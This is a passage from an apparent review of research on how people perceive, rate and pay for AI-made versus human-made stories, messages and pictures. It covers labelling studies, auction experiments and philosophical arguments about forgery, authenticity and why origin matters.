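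Abel and Johnson also asked whether a different author would have changed people's offers. Most (61.9%) said no, 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Those who favoured human writing mostly said it was more meaningful, and many said they cared about writers' livelihoods.

Among people who said they valued human writing more, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation and shortened reading time a little, but their offers hardly changed. This is the most striking sign of a gap between what people say and what they do. However, participants stated their preference after seeing a label, which may have influenced who claimed to prefer human work.

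The setting probably encouraged people to pay. Participants made their offers in the middle of the story, when they wanted to know what happened next and no human writer was offering a rival ending. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that results from the middle of a story may not apply to someone deciding whether to start one. The offers were also private, whereas a customer in a bookshop or on social media might buy human work partly to be seen supporting it.

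Raj and colleagues found a similar result in one of their 16 experiments. They let 864 people give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did. This is weak support because the basic AI label did not significantly lower ratings of the story's appeal in that experiment either.

### Messages from people you know

People can enjoy a story whoever wrote it, but a thank-you note is supposed to show that the sender is grateful. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all of them. The study varied what participants knew about who wrote the email and had them rate Alex on ten traits,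 such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

| What recipients knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be Alex's work or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Scores were measured in standard deviations from each email's average, and knowing that a chatbot had written the message lowered impressions of Alex by 1.69. That is more than three times the effect of the AI label on poems and six times its effect on Abel and Johnson's story. The comparison is rough because these recipients were judging the sender, not the text. That difference matters, though, because a friend who has a chatbot write a thank-you note reveals something about the friendship, while a bad story only wastes a few minutes of the reader's time.

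People who knew nothing about the source rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar model an uncertain recipient's impression as a weighted average of the impressions people form when they know the answer. On that assumption, recipients who heard that the email might be a chatbot's behaved as if the chance were

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 19%.

For recipients with no information, the same calculation gives a 0% chance of suspicion, with a margin of error that reaches only about 6%. The widow with the condolence letter would be typical of these participants.

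Zhu and Molnar call the recipients' impressions overly positive, and note that 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who used a chatbot for one message in two weeks may have written dozens without it, and may only have had it correct the spelling. A guess of 19% that a chatbot wrote an entire email could therefore be about right, or even too high. People who were not prompted to think about AI had no suspicion at all, which is much harder to defend as accurate.

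The same researchers got the same results in a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). People who often used chatbots for their own messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so, although they judged a sender slightly less harshly after learning about it, according to Molnar's account in The Conversation. Readers do suspect AI in some settings, such as book reviews, so they may just not think to look for it in personal messages.

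Live chat shows the same split between blind and labelled reactions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after emotional conversations, but only when they believed the AI was human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes the first experiment, in which 322 people exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers by text. All expected a human partner, but half were talking to a character played by PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old.

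Not every study finds a penalty. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that recipients' views of a text message did not change when they believed that AI may have helped to write it. That is a much weaker accusation than the one Alex faced, of sending a chatbot's words unchanged. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that even help can matter because people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If so, the label should make an apology seem less warm, but it might also make a message that blames the recipient less hurtful.

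How much the AI did may matter more for messages than for fiction. Raj and colleagues found that readers penalised a story written with AI's help as heavily as one written entirely by AI. But in an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023), cited by Zhu and Molnar, AI help made an apology seem less sincere and people less willing to forgive. These effects were smaller when the AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar.

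## Can viewers tell AI pictures apart, and do they mind them?

Viewers tell AI pictures from human ones slightly better than chance, at least once the obvious failures have been removed. They also tend to believe that a person made the picture they like best, especially if they hate AI art. Telling viewers that AI made a picture lowers their ratings of it, as it does with poems and stories. It may not lower the amount they pay, but the evidence for this is limited.

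### Fifty pictures on a blog

Scott Alexander ran the AI Art Turing Test, which supplied the worked example for d′, on his blog Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. He showed 24 well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to contemporary digital illustration, and 26 pictures submitted by people who make AI art, leaving out any with obvious defects. The 11,123 respondents judged whether a human or an AI had made each one, and the median respondent got 60% right. They were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people, and the general public may do worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing whether images, audio and text came from people or machines.

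The overall score averages over large differences between pictures. Respondents judged an AI-made street scene of Paris to be human-made 84% of the time, more often than all but two of the 24 human-made pictures. They judged a human artist's picture of a giant ship to be human-made only 16% of the time.

Much of this seems to come from style. Chen and colleagues grouped together pictures that the same people tended to call human. In one group of 18, which includes two anime girls, a starship and a dragon lady, respondents called the human-made pictures human 42% of the time on average and the AI-made ones 23%. For the other 32 pictures, which include religious scenes, landscapes and abstracts, the averages were 72% and 55%. Respondents were about equally good at separating human from AI work in both sets (d′ of roughly 0.5 and 0.4), but they leaned towards "AI" for the first and "human" for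 the second. As a result, they called AI-made pictures in the second set human more often than human-made pictures in the first.

Experience helped somewhat. Respondents who described art as their job or greatest passion got 67% right, against 59% for those who knew basically nothing about it. People who regularly generate or critique AI images got 65%. Frequent chatbot users did much better with text, flagging 93% of AI articles in Russell and colleagues' study, but Alexander had already removed the malformed hands and garbled text that a practised viewer would look for first.

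A much smaller study gives almost the same sensitivity. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) showed 33 high-school art students six human-made and six AI-made works. They were right 59.8% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the AI works, which Razak describes as equivalent to random guessing. Guessing would also give about 50% on the human works, though, and the students got about 70% of those right. Together these rates give a d′ of about 0.5, close to the 0.53 for Alexander's readers. The students could tell the two kinds apart a little and leaned towards answering "human".

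### The favourite looks human

After judging the pictures, Alexander's respondents named their favourite. AI had made the two most popular choices, a riverside café and a leafy lane, and six of the top ten. Chen and colleagues found that the 9,152 people who had both named a favourite and judged whether it was AI or human called it human 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time.

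Some people call most pictures human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so the raw gap could mislead. The researchers allowed for both with the model

*J*<sub>ij</sub> = β*F*<sub>ij</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here *J* is 1 if respondent *i* judged picture *j* to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if that picture was the respondent's favourite. The term α captures how often the respondent says "human" in general, γ captures how human-made the picture looks to respondents overall, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the extra probability of a "human" judgment associated with a picture being the respondent's favourite. It is estimated at 22.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 21.3 to 22.9.

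For all 50 pictures, a picture's fans were more likely than other respondents to think that a person had made it, by 5 to 38 percentage points. This was true even of pictures that fooled almost nobody. For example, 22% of fans of the AI picture of an ancient gate thought a person had made it, compared with 9% of other respondents.

The effect can't be mainly due to people loving famous paintings and knowing that a human painted them. It was 21.8 points for AI-made favourites and 22.4 for human-made ones, and it was just as large among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Fans of a style calling everything in that style human doesn't seem to explain most of the effect either, because it fell only slightly, to 20 points, when Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures in the same group.

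Liking a picture did not help respondents tell who had made it. AI made 56% of their favourites and 52% of the other pictures they judged. Respondents were about 21 points more accurate on human-made favourites than on other human-made pictures, and about 21 points less accurate on AI-made favourites than on other AI-made pictures.

### People who loathe AI art

Alexander also asked respondents to rate their opinion of AI art on an artistic level from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The table shows what those who answered 1, 3 or 5 chose and believed.

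| | Most negative | Neutral | Most positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was AI-made | 47% | 55% | 60% |
| Believed their AI-made favourite was human-made | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| Other respondents who judged those same AI pictures human | 54% | 47% | 38% |
| Favourite was AI-made and they believed it human | 37% | 38% | 34% |

A favourite picked at random would have been an AI picture 52% of the time. The respondents most hostile to AI art picked one 47% of the time, so their hostility only slightly reduced how often they chose AI pictures. Four in five of those who did choose one thought a person had made it.

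Part of the difference between hostile respondents and enthusiasts comes from which AI pictures they chose. Hostile respondents favoured ones that looked human-made to everybody, while enthusiasts were happy to pick ones that looked artificial. But even when both groups favoured the same AI picture, hostile respondents were about 9 points more likely to believe a human had made it.

The people who disliked AI art most were the most accurate group overall, at 64% correct against 60% for the enthusiasts (d′ of 0.72 against 0.53). Yet when their favourite picture was AI-made, they recognised it as AI only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the enthusiasts. Selection may explain much of this gap. Someone who dislikes AI art and has just labelled 50 pictures will probably avoid the ones they labelled as AI when asked for a favourite, so any AI picture they choose is likely to be one they mistook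 for human work.

More than a third of the most hostile respondents therefore liked something without knowing that AI had made it, like the widow with the condolence letter before she learned about the chatbot. The responses don't show whether they liked their favourite any less after reading the answers. They also gave their opinion of AI art only after taking the test, so their experience with particular pictures may have shaped that opinion rather than the other way round.

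### Does liking produce the belief, or the belief the liking?

Chen and colleagues give two main explanations for why people's favourite pictures look human-made. People may treat their own pleasure as evidence about the maker, reasoning that a picture that moves them must come from somebody with something to express. Or they may enjoy a picture more because they already believe that a person made it.

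Both accounts have some support. If belief raises liking, the effect should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship. As expected, it was larger among those most negative about AI art (24.8 points) than among the most positive (16.6 points). But 16.6 points is still a lot for people who think highly of AI art, and people can take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a human made it without disliking AI. Respondents could write explanations for six of the pictures, and a few made this inference explicitly. One wrote "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". However, only 1.7% of the 49,268 explanations mentioned beauty, emotion, creativity or similar merits, while 13.9% mentioned technical matters such as hands or inconsistencies.

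The order of the questions can't settle the matter for pictures. Respondents named a favourite after making all their judgments, so they could have chosen from the pictures they had already called human.

Chen and colleagues therefore looked at poetry, where the order was reversed. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 230 people who had no information about authorship rated each poem and only then said whether a human or an AI had written it. Each extra point of quality on the seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of a "human" judgment. The increase was nearly the same for AI poems (11.7) and human ones (11.4). Readers linked quality with human authorship even though they rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30) than the human ones (4.18).

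Poems that a reader judged to be human-written scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader judged to be AI-written, after adjusting for differences between the poems. Labelling poems as human or AI-written produced a similar gap of 0.81 points in the same experiment.

Readers' guesses about authorship could have influenced their ratings even though they rated the poems first. The consent page had described the study as being about perceptions of authorship in poetry, so they could easily have formed a hunch about the author within a line or two. In an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues (2018), 65 people rated 60 images and sorted them into computer-generated and man-made, some rating first and others sorting first. People gave lower ratings to the images they took for computer-generated, and the order of the tasks made no difference.

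Two other processes could produce the same pattern. A viewer might sense an intention behind a picture, which raises both their liking for it and their belief that a person made it. Or viewers might want to give consistent answers. Neither the picture data nor the poetry data can rule these out, because neither study changed how much people liked a work while holding everything else fixed.

Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that might show whether people think a human made a picture because they like it, or like it because they think a human made it. A good mood makes people report more satisfaction with life in general, but not if someone points out the cause of the mood. A researcher could likewise give viewers a source of pleasure unrelated to the picture, perhaps pleasant music, and remind half of them about it. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and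 judging it human-made if people take their pleasure as a sign of a human maker, but it should change very little if belief drives the liking. The reminder would have to work without affecting viewers' attention or suspicions, which is hard to guarantee.

### What a label does to a picture

Because the label experiments randomly assign what people are told about a picture's origin, they show that telling people a machine made a picture lowers their opinion of it. We don't yet know whether liking a picture also affects what people believe about its origin.

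The finding is older than today's image generators. Chen and colleagues point to comparable effects in Kirk and colleagues' 2009 brain-imaging study of paintings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a later experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when a label said AI had generated them.

Horton, White and Iyengar, three researchers at Columbia Business School, ran six experiments with 2,965 people. They used 28 pictures, half made by human artists, including minor pieces by Gauguin and Warhol, and half AI imitations of those styles. In the first experiment, 119 people each rated all 28 pictures, a random half of which were labelled as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings by about half a standard deviation, even though more than 70% of the participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

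Labelling pictures as AI-made lowered some ratings more than others. When each person saw only one type of label, ratings of how colourful or complex the pictures were barely changed, but AI-labelled pictures still seemed less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones. In one exercise, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62% below art labelled as human-made. Viewers apparently saw much the same picture but thought less of what had gone into it. Most of those who saw only AI labels were still willing to call the pictures art.

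The Columbia researchers then tested whether seeing AI work changes how people judge human work. They showed people two pictures in a row. When the second was labelled human-made, people rated it as more creative if the first was labelled AI-made than if both were labelled human-made. The second picture was the same in both cases, so the higher rating must have come from the comparison. This fits Neef and colleagues' finding that human-labelled pictures gained from appearing in a mixed set.

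Horton concludes from this that artists could charge more by reminding customers that much of the art sold online is algorithmic and theirs is made by hand. This advice goes further than the evidence, because the reliable effect in the experiments was that the human work seemed more creative. Participants estimated what pictures were worth but didn't buy any, and people may estimate generously when they aren't spending money.

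Pictures that the researchers described as joint work by a human and an AI ranked below human-made work and above work by AI alone. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers of fiction did not favor joint work over AI work in this way. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine what an artist contributes to a joint picture than what a writer contributes to a joint story, though neither set of experiments tested that.

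### Auctions of pictures that nobody can place

Some buyers have paid high prices for art that was openly made by machine. In November 2024 a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot artist, sold at auction for $1.08 million. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) reports that Christie's first AI art auction, held in early 2025, totalled $728,784, and describes protests from artists over how AI companies had used existing work. These buyers accepted AI art, but they may have been paying for a famous first or a talking point, and none of them was offered a human-made equivalent at the same price.

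To test indifference properly, researchers need AI and human pictures that are equally good and equally hard to identify, and they need bidders to spend real money. Lane, Pickard and Walker published a plan for doing this, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), before they ran their experiment:

1. They would gather 100 public-domain pictures by human artists and generate 100 more with Midjourney, using either Claude's descriptions of imaginary artworks or Midjourney's own descriptions of real ones.
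2. Online participants, who knew that half of the pictures came from AI, would give the percentage chance that a human had made each one. The researchers would keep only the pictures whose average did not differ significantly from 50%.
3. Other participants, who didn't know the source of any picture, would say how much they would pay for a small print of it, from £0 to £15. The researchers would choose ten human pictures spread evenly across the range of prices, then the AI pictures that came closest to them in price.
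4. Students at Newcastle University would bid for the prints in sealed second-price auctions, in groups of four. Some would bid on human pictures and others on AI pictures, and only half of each would know the source.

The same pictures are used to test detection, blind preference and indifference. Each student would bid on ten prints, but only one round, drawn at random, would count.

An average that doesn't differ significantly from 50% is usually weak evidence that people can't tell, but this test is fairly strict. The researchers planned to collect about 125 judgments per picture. Given the spread of answers they later reported, a picture would qualify only if its average fell within about five points of 50%. Across the initial set, participants gave the correct source an average chance of about 56%, so there was some detectable difference for the selection to remove.

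Although the average was near 50%, many participants must have had firm opinions about particular pictures and disagreed with each other, because their answers were spread about as widely as if they had picked numbers evenly from 0 to 100. A student bidding without a label may also have felt quite sure who made the print.

Lane and colleagues predicted that disclosure would lower bids on AI prints and raise bids on human ones, and that informed bidders would offer more for the human prints. *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production* is their 2025 working paper. Going by its title, bidders who knew the source did not reliably pay extra for human work. This would contradict both the team's prediction and what experiments with labels and ratings suggest.

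Even if the average bids had been identical, the experiment would have been too small to rule out a premium of 50p for a human-made print. The plan was for 60 students in each of the four groups, and the bids of informed students had a standard deviation of £2.33, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 84p either way. The pictures were also in the public domain and sold by the researchers, so nobody could use a bid to support an artist. Many of Abel and Johnson's readers gave writers' livelihoods as a reason to pay more for human work, and that reason did not apply in this auction.

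The team planned a larger experiment for June and July 2026, with Heinrich, an economist at Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), as a fourth member. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), replaces the students with a sample of the British public and adds a second product, mugs printed with haiku. The human haiku come from the Project Gutenberg archive and the AI haiku from Claude. Some of the human pictures now come from art students, who gave permission for resale. Each bidder has £12 to spend.

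With 252 people in each group, the new experiment should usually detect a difference of about 58p, half the smallest difference the first could detect. The researchers again predicted lower bids for AI work, for both prints and mugs, despite their earlier result. They also dropped the groups that bid without knowing the source. Without relying on the hypothetical prices from the selection stage, the experiment therefore can't show whether a gap between informed bidders comes from the label on the human work, the label on the AI work or a remaining difference in quality.

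TUHH announced the resulting working paper, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), on 23 July without giving its results. Its full title refers to consumer "preferences" where the earlier one had "indifference", which may hint at less uniform results than those of the first auctions. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) also suggests that the question is still open, as it describes a study in which consumers valued human-made work more highly.

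Lane and colleagues' results and Columbia's could both be right, because the two teams put people in different situations. In both auction experiments, each bidder saw only human work or only AI work. The Columbia researchers found that people valued human work more when they had just seen something labeled as AI. A shopper at an art fair who passes a stall of AI prints on the way to a stall of handmade ones is closer to the Columbia participants.

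## Why do people mind the origin of something they cannot tell apart?

Someone who pays extra for a handmade print, when the AI print on the next stall looks just as good, is paying for something that isn't visible in either picture. A popular argument holds that this preference is a mistake and that it will disappear as AI improves:

1. If people can't tell an AI-made item from a human-made one, they can't perceive any difference between the two.
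2. Only differences that people can perceive affect how good an item is.
3. So the two items are equally good, and anyone who pays more for the human one is making a mistake.
4. People will stop making the mistake and buy whichever item is cheaper.

The first step fails when two recordings sound different but nobody knows which one a machine made. It holds when an AI item looks or sounds exactly like a human one, so that is the fairest case for judging the other steps. The last step doesn't follow from the third, because people can go on making a mistake for centuries while shops sell to them. Philosophers were already disputing the remaining step, the second, in the 1960s because of forged paintings.

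### The forged Vermeers

After the First World War, critics dismissed the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. To humiliate them, he decided to forge a Vermeer and reveal the trick once they had praised it. He used badger-hair brushes, ground his own lapis lazuli and painted on old canvases. In 1937 an esteemed authority on Dutch art called the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren preferred the money to revenge and went on to forge over a dozen paintings. He confessed only after the Second World War, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and some critics refused to believe him.

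The confession didn't change a single brushstroke, so it is hard to say why anyone should admire the painting less afterwards, and formalists think nobody should. According to an essay in Aeon (2019), the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in 1959 that we should judge a picture only by its perceptible properties, and not by who made it, when or how. In 1965 Alfred Lessing applied this to van Meegeren and concluded that a perfect fake loses nothing aesthetically. Lessing agreed that the *Emmaus* lacked originality, since Vermeer had worked out that way of painting three centuries earlier, but thought this was a fact about art history and not about the picture's beauty. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that a buyer who prefers an inferior original to an excellent forgery is confused or a snob.

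Formalists can argue that critics who had praised the *Emmaus* for what they saw in it had no reason to withdraw the praise, and that those who had praised it because they thought it was a Vermeer hadn't really been judging the painting.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman replied in 1968 with a thought experiment about a Rembrandt and a perfect copy of it. *What's in a Fake?* in The Wilson Quarterly summarises his argument as saying that just knowing one of the two is a forgery shapes how we perceive it. Goodman reasoned that someone who can't tell the pictures apart today may learn to do so. Knowing which is the copy gives them reason to think there may be a difference to find, and it changes how they look at the pictures, because they are now training their eye.

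Van Meegeren's career supports this. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton suggests that the *Emmaus* was a plausible Vermeer, but that each accepted forgery made the next one look more authentic, because experts were comparing it with van Meegeren's own earlier work. The forgeries gradually took on more of his own style, and some of the later ones now look so poor that it is hard to see how they fooled anyone. AI text has likewise become recognisable to some readers. In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent ChatGPT users could spot AI-written articles that occasional users couldn't.

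But Goodman's reply only works if there is a difference to discover, so it gives no reason to mind the origin of a copy that people will never be able to tell from the original, however long they study it.

### What the artist achieved

Dutton, also a philosopher, offers a reason that doesn't depend on seeing better. In his example, Smith is dazzled by the pianist's speed on a new recording of Liszt's very difficult *Transcendental Etudes*. Then Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is exactly the same.

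Dutton thinks that Smith is right to be disappointed, because Smith was admiring something that no person had actually done with ten fingers. On this view every work of art is partly a performance, even a painting whose maker died centuries ago, and to appreciate it we need some idea of the problem the artist faced. For example, the pale pink robe and blue-grey cloak of a Madonna may look pleasant together to any viewer, but one who knows that fifteenth-century Italian painters had to make the robe red and the cloak blue can also see a clever solution to an awkward rule.

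Dutton objects to a forgery mainly because it misrepresents an achievement, and much less because it carries the wrong name. A musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance has misled the audience, even though every note is the musician's own. By contrast, if some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, readers wouldn't have to reappraise them much. This helps explain why people might care a great deal when a machine replaces a poet but very little when another competent poet does.

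Dutton's account gives people much more reason to object to hidden AI than to labelled AI, because an honest label doesn't misrepresent anything. Dutton expects that Smith could come to admire the engineers' skill once he knew what they had done. The label could still lower people's admiration. The philosopher Kendall Walton, commenting on an early draft of Dutton's article, observed that if an all-powerful God made the Grand Canyon, it was hardly an achievement, because making it was too easy to be impressive. Many people seem to feel the same way about a picture that a machine made in ten seconds.

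Dutton's argument is weak, at least for predicting what people will buy, because he treats the link between art and achievement as part of the concept of art and not as a fact about audiences. If audiences stopped caring about achievement, Dutton could reply that they were no longer treating the pictures as art, but that would not stop them from buying AI prints. The argument also hardly applies to a dentist's hold message, which patients don't hear as anybody's achievement.

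### What non-philosophers think

*What Is Wrong with Aesthetic Empiricism?* reports three studies testing whether only perceptible properties matter to ordinary people. The studies used the kind of case philosophers invent, in which two works look or sound identical but differ in their history or in how they were made.

Most of the people the researchers asked didn't think such hidden differences could affect a work's beauty. They were much more divided about expressive qualities such as intensity, and most thought the differences did matter for originality and technical achievement. Most therefore agreed with Lessing about beauty but not about achievement, and the second step of the argument fails for anyone who values both.

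The results fit the Columbia experiments, in which an AI label affected how skilful a picture seemed more than how colourful it seemed. They fit less well with the experiment in which an AI label lowered ratings of paintings' beauty. Perhaps people believe that origin can't affect beauty, but let it affect their ratings anyway.

### Veblen's spoon

In 1899 the economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen compared a silver spoon handmade by a skilled metalworker with a machine-made copy in base metal. Even if nobody could tell them apart by looking, people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was. According to Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, Veblen thought this was mainly because it cost more and owning it displayed wealth.

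If Veblen was right, the human premium should be largest where other people can see the purchase. It would be large for a handmade print over the fireplace and hardly anything for a novel on a phone. That could be one reason the AI label didn't lower the offers Abel and Johnson's readers made in private. Cheap AI work could then also make human work more valuable as a status symbol, much as factory-made furniture did for handmade furniture.

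Literature scholars Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni, who wrote the Open Forum article, think Veblen was wrong about the spoons. They believe people value handmade things for the labour and expertise that went into them, and would do so even with no one to impress. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the price constant and changing only the story of how the object was made.

### Authenticity and effort

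The simplest psychological explanation is that people want the real thing. In *What's wrong with an art fake?*, Wolz and Carbon showed people identical pictures labelled either "original" or "copy". People rated the supposed copies lower and thought less of the artist's talent.

Authenticity has a second meaning, closer to sincerity. A letter or a poem is authentic in this sense if it expresses what its writer felt. Raj and colleagues found that people who marked down stories labelled as AI-made also thought them less authentic. That doesn't explain much unless we know what people think these stories lack, since many would call a story inauthentic simply because AI wrote it.

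One possible reason is that people value effort. Kruger and colleagues (2004) gave people the same poem and told them that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it, and those who heard 18 rated it higher. People use time spent as a clue to quality when quality is hard to judge, which counts against AI work. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically guessed that a story had taken about 25 times as long to write when it carried a human name as when it carried Claude's.

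The average ratings differed only slightly, though. If readers cared mostly about effort, the difference should have been much larger. People also admire some works that took almost no effort. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* mentions the philosopher Raphaël Millière's example of an artist who leaves a canvas in a forest and lets the weather do the rest. The idea is original enough to make up for the lack of work, though it wouldn't be if many artists did the same.

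### The belief that somebody meant it

People may also want a work to come from a mind that meant something by it. Children make this distinction early. According to Behavioral Scientist, three-year-olds call the same splotch of paint a spill if told it was an accident and a painting if told someone made it on purpose.

Adults are more flexible about what counts as art than about who counts as an artist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) describes a study by Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022). Participants considered AI-generated paintings to be art about as readily as human ones, but they were much less willing to call the AI an artist and rarely credited it with mental states such as intentions. In later work, Mikalonytė and Kneer found that some people accept even accidental objects as art. So many people can consider an AI picture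 art even though it lacks something they value in a human one.

Labels don't always override what people see. In an experiment by Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), students compared abstract expressionist paintings with paintings by children and animals. They preferred the professionals' work and judged it better, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. They often explained choosing a professional's painting by referring to the artist's intentions, so they apparently saw signs of a mind at work and trusted those signs over the label. A good AI picture contains the same signs, which may be why viewers tend to credit the pictures they like to a human. Once they learn that no human made the picture, nothing in it can restore their impression of a mind at work.

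It seems hard to persuade people that a machine has something to express. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, praising AI's abilities to readers beforehand didn't shrink the penalty. Murray and Tersigni find an AI-generated story about heartbreak deceptive, however well it reads, because the AI has never had its heart broken.

### The artist's hand

The last psychological explanation is contagion. People may feel that an object carries something of whoever touched it. For example, a visitor might feel awe in front of the original Declaration of Independence because the founders handled that very sheet.

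The psychologist Ellen Winner and colleagues showed participants a painting and an identical copy, which they credited to the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. According to Behavioral Scientist, people devalued the forger's copy most, as one would expect, since forgery is dishonest and a forged picture is worth less. But they also devalued the assistant's copy more than the artist's, even though neither was a fraud, the artist had signed both, and both would sell for the same amount. This makes Veblen's explanation unlikely here, because the assistant's copy would have displayed just as much wealth.

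Winner concludes that what remained was knowing that the work "was touched by the hand and the mind of the artist". However, The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, reports from a talk Winner gave there that participants' judgments of which copy was more beautiful or better overall showed no difference between the artist's copy and the assistant's. The painting was by April Gornik, and both copies were priced at $53,000. The two accounts are compatible if the artist's involvement affected other judgments, such as how original or creative the copy seemed. That would match the studies of aesthetic empiricism, where most people thought that a work's history could affect its originality but not its beauty.

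This experiment is also problematic as evidence for contagion, because Gornik neither painted the assistant's copy nor directed how it was painted. Participants might or might not have felt the same if she had dictated every brushstroke without touching the canvas.

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) came closer to separating the two, with five experiments in which people read about an original object and a duplicate of it. Jarrett (2012) describes two of the comparisons. In one, two painters had produced near-identical pictures, either because the second had copied the first or by coincidence. People valued the second picture more when it was a coincidence, presumably because its painter had then created something rather than reproduced it. This supports Dutton's idea that people value the performance. In the other, people valued a sculpture more if the sculptor had been physically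 involved in making it than if he had not. He had designed it either way, so the extra value seems to come from his touch.

Whether people mind an object's origin depends on what kind of thing they believe it is. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes an experiment about an object called Tamble, which a student had made by pouring liquid plastic into a mould. Half the participants read that Tamble was a sculpture and half that it was a tool. Those who thought it was a tool considered a replica to be the same thing as the original, but those who thought it was a sculpture were less likely to say this about some replicas. A firm selling AI work might therefore meet less resistance to its instruction manuals than to its poems, even if the same model wrote both.

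However, contagion can't explain much of the disclosure penalty for text and pictures on a screen. Nobody has touched the copy of a story that appears on a reader's phone, and most participants in the label experiments never handled an object. Contagion is more likely to matter for paintings, pottery and signed books. It might also matter for voices, because a recording is a direct trace of one person's breath and throat, but none of these experiments tested that.

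### Objections on behalf of other people

Someone can find an AI picture beautiful, believe it is real art, and still refuse to buy it because they think the sale harms illustrators. This moral reason concerns the people affected by the work, whereas the psychological explanations concern what the buyer gets from it.

One such reason is concern for people's livelihoods, which many of Abel and Johnson's readers gave for wanting to pay more for human writing. Many other people worry about jobs too. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Erin Davis, 2025) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in which 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

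Another reason is lack of consent. Artists who protested against Christie's AI auction objected that AI companies had used existing work without permission. This objection can grow as AI improves. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers preferred AI prose after training a model on an author's complete works, a use that an author who was never asked might resent most.

These reasons depend on different facts. If a parish newsletter uses an AI drawing to fill a space it would otherwise have left blank, no illustrator has lost a fee, but the artists whose work trained the model may still have a grievance. Training the model only on licensed work would remove that grievance, but illustrators could still lose their jobs to it. In both cases, the drawing would still have no human mind behind it and take no more effort to make. Researchers could vary these facts one at a time to see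 which ones reduce the penalty. Without such an experiment, an illustrator's customer who says "I don't like AI art" could have any of these reasons in mind.

People's own explanations are unreliable, since someone who feels vaguely repelled by AI art may give whatever reason sounds most respectable. A broader survey, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), was meant to avoid this by asking people about the qualities of each AI use before asking how acceptable it was. It covered 100 ways of using or treating AI, from having a romance with a robot to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each of 589 Americans saw 12 of them and marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability.

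Those five qualities together predicted the average acceptability of a use very accurately. Better technology can reduce risk and increase benefit, but it won't obviously make anything more natural, and it can make dishonesty easier. People also disagreed a great deal. Differences between the uses explained only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise.

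### Would better AI remove the objection?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School put this question to the American public in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They distinguish two kinds of resistance to AI. People with performance-based concerns think that AI isn't accurate, reliable or cheap enough yet, so their resistance should fade as it improves. People with principle-based objections think that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs.

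*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which 2,357 adults each rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations. They rated each job twice, once for AI as it was at the time and once for an imaginary AI that did the job better than humans at a lower cost. They also answered questions designed to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

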